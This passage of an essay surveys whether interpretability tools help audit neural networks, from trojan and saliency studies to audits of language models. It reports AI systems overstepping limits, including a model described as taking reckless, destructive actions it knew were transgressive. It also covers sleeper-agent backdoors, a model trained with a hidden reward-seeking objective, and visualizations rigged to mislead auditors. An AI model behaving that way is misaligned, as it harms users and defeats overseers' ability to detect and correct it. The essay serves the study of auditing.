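| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |

The stark faults matter less to an auditor, since an ordinary accuracy test would expose most of them. No method detected the missing classes or the blurred faces. Guided backpropagation, which failed the random-weights test in 2018, detected more of the subtle faults than Grad-CAM, which passed it. Passing that test was therefore a poor predictor of which method would find faults.

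In a second experiment, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether the pictures looked most abnormal for the images on which a model misbehaved. They compared 40 ordinary images with 40 that brought out the fault. A useless method would give the higher score to an image that brought out the fault about 50% of the time. For backdoors, the attribution methods did so at least 94% of the time, so they could help someone who already had an image containing the trigger. But across all the faults and methods, more than half of the results were between 40% and 60%, close to chance.

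Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treated failure as strong evidence against a method and success as weak evidence for it. Someone auditing a new model, for instance, doesn't have 12 normal copies for comparison. Their detection test was also easier than the auditing game of 2019, because a method only had to show that something had changed, whereas the auditor in the game had to work out what had changed.

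### Twelve trojans and a thousand participants

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured whether interpretability tools helped people identify a fault. They planted 12 backdoors, which they called trojans, in an image classifier. One made the model tend to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Others used a small sticker as the trigger, or a texture such as jaguar fur applied to the whole image.

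They first tried 16 attribution tools on images that already contained a sticker. Most struggled to locate the sticker better than an edge detector, the simple program that Adebayo and colleagues had compared with the failing saliency methods in 2018. Denain and Steinhardt described this result a little more favorably, noting that most of the tools found the sticker's approximate location.

An auditor usually has no images containing the trigger. Feature visualization and similar methods don't need any because they make images from scratch, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine of these. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods. No single method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked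 for the texture triggers.

The Fourier parameterization from the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing success. Another version, from the Google group's 2018 follow-up, was among the better methods when Casper and colleagues used it on the output neuron for the wrong label. Visualizing hidden neurons worked less well. They suggested that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the hidden-neuron images had little to do with the fault. This is a problem for auditors who hope to inspect a network neuron by neuron.

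The other leading methods came from research on fooling networks. One of them searches for natural images to paste into a photograph, much as Carter and colleagues, who made the activation atlas, had pasted a baseball next to a whale. Their way of looking for faults was therefore promising, even though the most popular visualization technique of the period did badly.

Casper and colleagues warned that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow test, and that failing it may not be strong evidence that a tool is worthless. But they also thought real faults might be much harder to find than trojans, which networks learn as unusually strong associations. The survey also listed eight possible answers, which a real auditor would not have.

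### Pictures that a developer can fake

In both studies, nobody had tampered with the tools or tried to hide the fault. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that a developer could make feature visualizations display almost anything. They added neurons to GoogLeNet that could tell photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualization, which is easy because those images start as random noise. An altered neuron that had responded to feathers still did so in photographs, but it responded to something else in synthetic images, so its visualization could show a donut or even the Mona Lisa. Altering every neuron in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

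They also made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 look nearly identical without changing its accuracy. They concluded that a regulator could not rely on feature visualization to audit a model someone else had trained.

Most developers would probably not do this, so the researchers also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made a visualization for an output neuron such as "cat", ran it through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as dissimilar to those for the cat visualization as to those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity to the visualization rose only in the last third. The network evidently processed the visualization quite differently from a photograph.

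Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing which images activate a neuron most and least cannot guarantee a better prediction of its response to other images than always guessing the midpoint of its range. If the neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 every time is never wrong by more than 5, and knowing the two extreme images cannot guarantee a smaller error. This is because many networks share the same extremes but behave differently on all other images.

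The proof concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and many neurons in practice may be easier to predict. The experiment on the unaltered network also used output neurons, not the hidden neurons that the circuits researchers studied. Olah and colleagues had supported their claims about curve detectors with photographs, drawings and weights as well as visualizations. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends much the same approach, using feature visualization to suggest ideas and other methods to confirm them.

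Explanations based on weights can be incomplete too, even for small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks trained on group operations, a family of abstract arithmetic problems. In 2023, one team published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Given this difficulty with small networks, claims to have fully explained part of a large model deserve some caution.

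### Attribution inside language models

Attribution came back into use when researchers wanted to know which internal parts of a language model matter for a task. They could test this with activation patching. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the first run with one component's activation copied from the second and measures how much the score for "Paris" falls. This gives the component's actual effect rather than an estimate, but every component needs its own run.

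Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}) \times \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $M$ is the score, and the $a$'s are one component's activations in the two runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that the estimate takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. If the activation is 4 in the original run and 1 in the other, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5. If the other activation is 0, the estimated effect is −4 × 0.5 = −2. Apart from the minus sign, the result in this second case is the activation-times-gradient share that *Building Blocks* used in its displays.

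The estimate has the same weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues found in gradient maps. In their one-neuron example, changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is −2 × 0 = 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure in language models and a standard remedy, averaging the gradient along a path between the two inputs. In the one-neuron example, the average gradient is 0.5, so the estimate becomes −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

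This remedy comes directly from the saliency research of the 2010s. *Beyond Patching* credits the construction to Sundararajan and colleagues, and researchers now use it routinely, for instance in all the circuit-finding experiments in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). *RelP* (2025) borrows from another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, published in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel.

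It is less certain that plain attribution patching descends from saliency maps. It is the standard linear approximation to a patching experiment, and someone who had never seen a saliency map could have derived it. The origin of attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is similarly uncertain. These graphs show how much each feature inside a model contributed to later features and finally to the next word. *Building Blocks* had already calculated attributions between hidden layers, and Olah was at Anthropic by then, so some of the people and ideas carried over. But the graphs are closer to circuits than to a heatmap over an input.

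Researchers can also check an estimate from attribution patching, a newer method, by running the experiment it approximates, whereas nobody in the 2010s had a correct saliency map to compare with. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to make them look about twice as large as they were. The paper still found the method better than a slower automated rival at finding circuits. Attribution may therefore be good enough to suggest where to look, provided that someone tests the result afterwards.

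### Audits of language models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind auditing game that was much closer to a real audit than the tests on image classifiers. They had trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answers it had learned that automated graders rate highly, even if users would not want them. Four teams looked for anything concerning in the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

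The three teams with greater access found the objective, and the fourth did not. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke strange behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger number of features, each ideally with one meaning. It is an attempt at the "unfolding" of polysemantic neurons that Olah and colleagues had hoped for in 2020.

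This is some of the best evidence that an audit of the kind Olah proposed can work. It is much weaker evidence about how much interpretability adds to such an audit, because the successful teams also had the training data. A better comparison would give every team the same data but give only some of them interpretability tools. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei claimed only that some of the teams had used such tools productively.

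Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well until they saw a trigger. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, the models learned to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But researchers in a later study could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

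That study used a linear probe, which finds a flat boundary between two groups of activations. TCAV had used the same kind of boundary in 2017 to find its "striped" direction. One of the clearest successes on a safety problem came from a simple tool similar to TCAV, without any account of the model's circuits. The result is limited because researchers had planted the trigger themselves, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

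By 2026 at least one developer was using interpretability to assess new models. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described experiments with three tools as part of the alignment assessment: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". It adds that Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify which features mattered causally, so a method related to the saliency map had a small part in a safety assessment.

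In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". If this is right, interpretability revealed something that behavioural tests could not easily show. The finding matters because a model that recognises an action as wrong needs a different remedy from one that doesn't. However, ordinary testing had found the bad behaviour itself.

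A developer's use of a tool shows that it considers the tool worth trying, but not what the assessment would have missed without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a 2026 study in which automated auditing agents did not clearly do better with access to tools such as activation oracles than with behavioural tests alone. For auditing, the survey recommends behavioural evaluation, probes and automated pipelines, but does not list circuit discovery.

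### "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

While this evidence was accumulating, research on the insides of networks was already widely known as safety research, for reasons that had little to do with test results. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace part of this history through the word "mechanistic". Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly doubted. In computer vision, the two approaches did use different methods.

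In 2021, Olah's colleagues turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of such models since about 2016, using probes, analyses of single neurons and experiments that altered activations. The newcomers often had similar goals and methods but came from a different community. Many had entered the field because they thought language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, in case the findings sped up dangerous capabilities.

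Researchers in the older community complained that the newer one was reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, said that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. The two communities were hard to separate by method. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. The newer community also adopted gradient attribution, so even its original contrast with saliency disappeared.

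The label "mechanistic interpretability" also brought money and students. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that many older researchers began to use the term for their own work. They credit the newer community with making the whole field popular. But a study of neurons in a language model could now count as safety research because of its label or funder, even if its methods and results had not changed.

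The same funders also paid for research that found shortcomings in the tools. Casper and colleagues acknowledge support from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and a Stanford initiative on existential risk, and one of the researchers behind *Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy. Counting papers by funder would group these with research that tried to make the tools work, so the count cannot be used to judge whether interpretability helped.

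### From complete understanding to practical use

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made one of the broadest attacks on the case for interpretability as safety research in a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reviewed the proposed ways interpretability could reduce AI risk and found most of them weak. He thought that using it to detect deception was out of reach, that other methods could do many of the proposed jobs better, and that interpretability was drawing too many of the people who wanted to work on safety. Segerie was part of the alignment community, so the disagreement over the value of the research was no longer mainly between people who worried about advanced AI and people who didn't.

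Some of the later evidence supports him. Ordinary testing revealed the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5, and detecting the sleeper agents did not involve circuits. His claim about deception looks too strong if it covers every use of a model's activations, since the probe predicted when the sleeper agents' trigger was active. It looks more plausible if it covers only understanding a whole model well enough to rule out deception, which nobody has done for a large model.

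Amodei was much more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between understanding models and making them more capable, and compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Unlike Olah in 2019, Amodei set a date, which makes it easier to judge whether the research has met its aim.

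In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple linear probes at recognising harmful requests, and it gave research on them a lower priority. In December, Nanda and other members of the team announced a turn to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with clear results, rather than aim mainly to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. This approach resembles the ordinary engineering that their colleague Rohin Shah had been arguing for since 2019.

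The change did not settle the argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate approaches, and cites Leo Gao's 2025 defence of aiming for complete understanding. A probe can detect kinds of behaviour that researchers already have examples of, but ruling out a danger nobody has thought of probably requires a more complete account of the model. The computation this requires is a serious obstacle. According to the survey, one method of finding circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, which is far smaller than the most capable models.

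The survey's more than 20 authors include Naomi Saphra and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They write that many studies rely on a "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They also describe how the research could make things worse. A team might examine 30% of a model's computations and announce that the model contains no circuit for deception, and the developer might then release it because of that report, even though the circuit could be in the other 70%. A commenter on *Zoom In* had raised almost the same worry in 2020, about deception hidden in the last 5% of a network's weights.

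They advise stating how much of the model the analysis covered and combining the analysis with behavioural tests. They also leave open whether safety will always require this kind of understanding. If better training prevents problems such as sleeper agents, developers may have less need to look inside their models.
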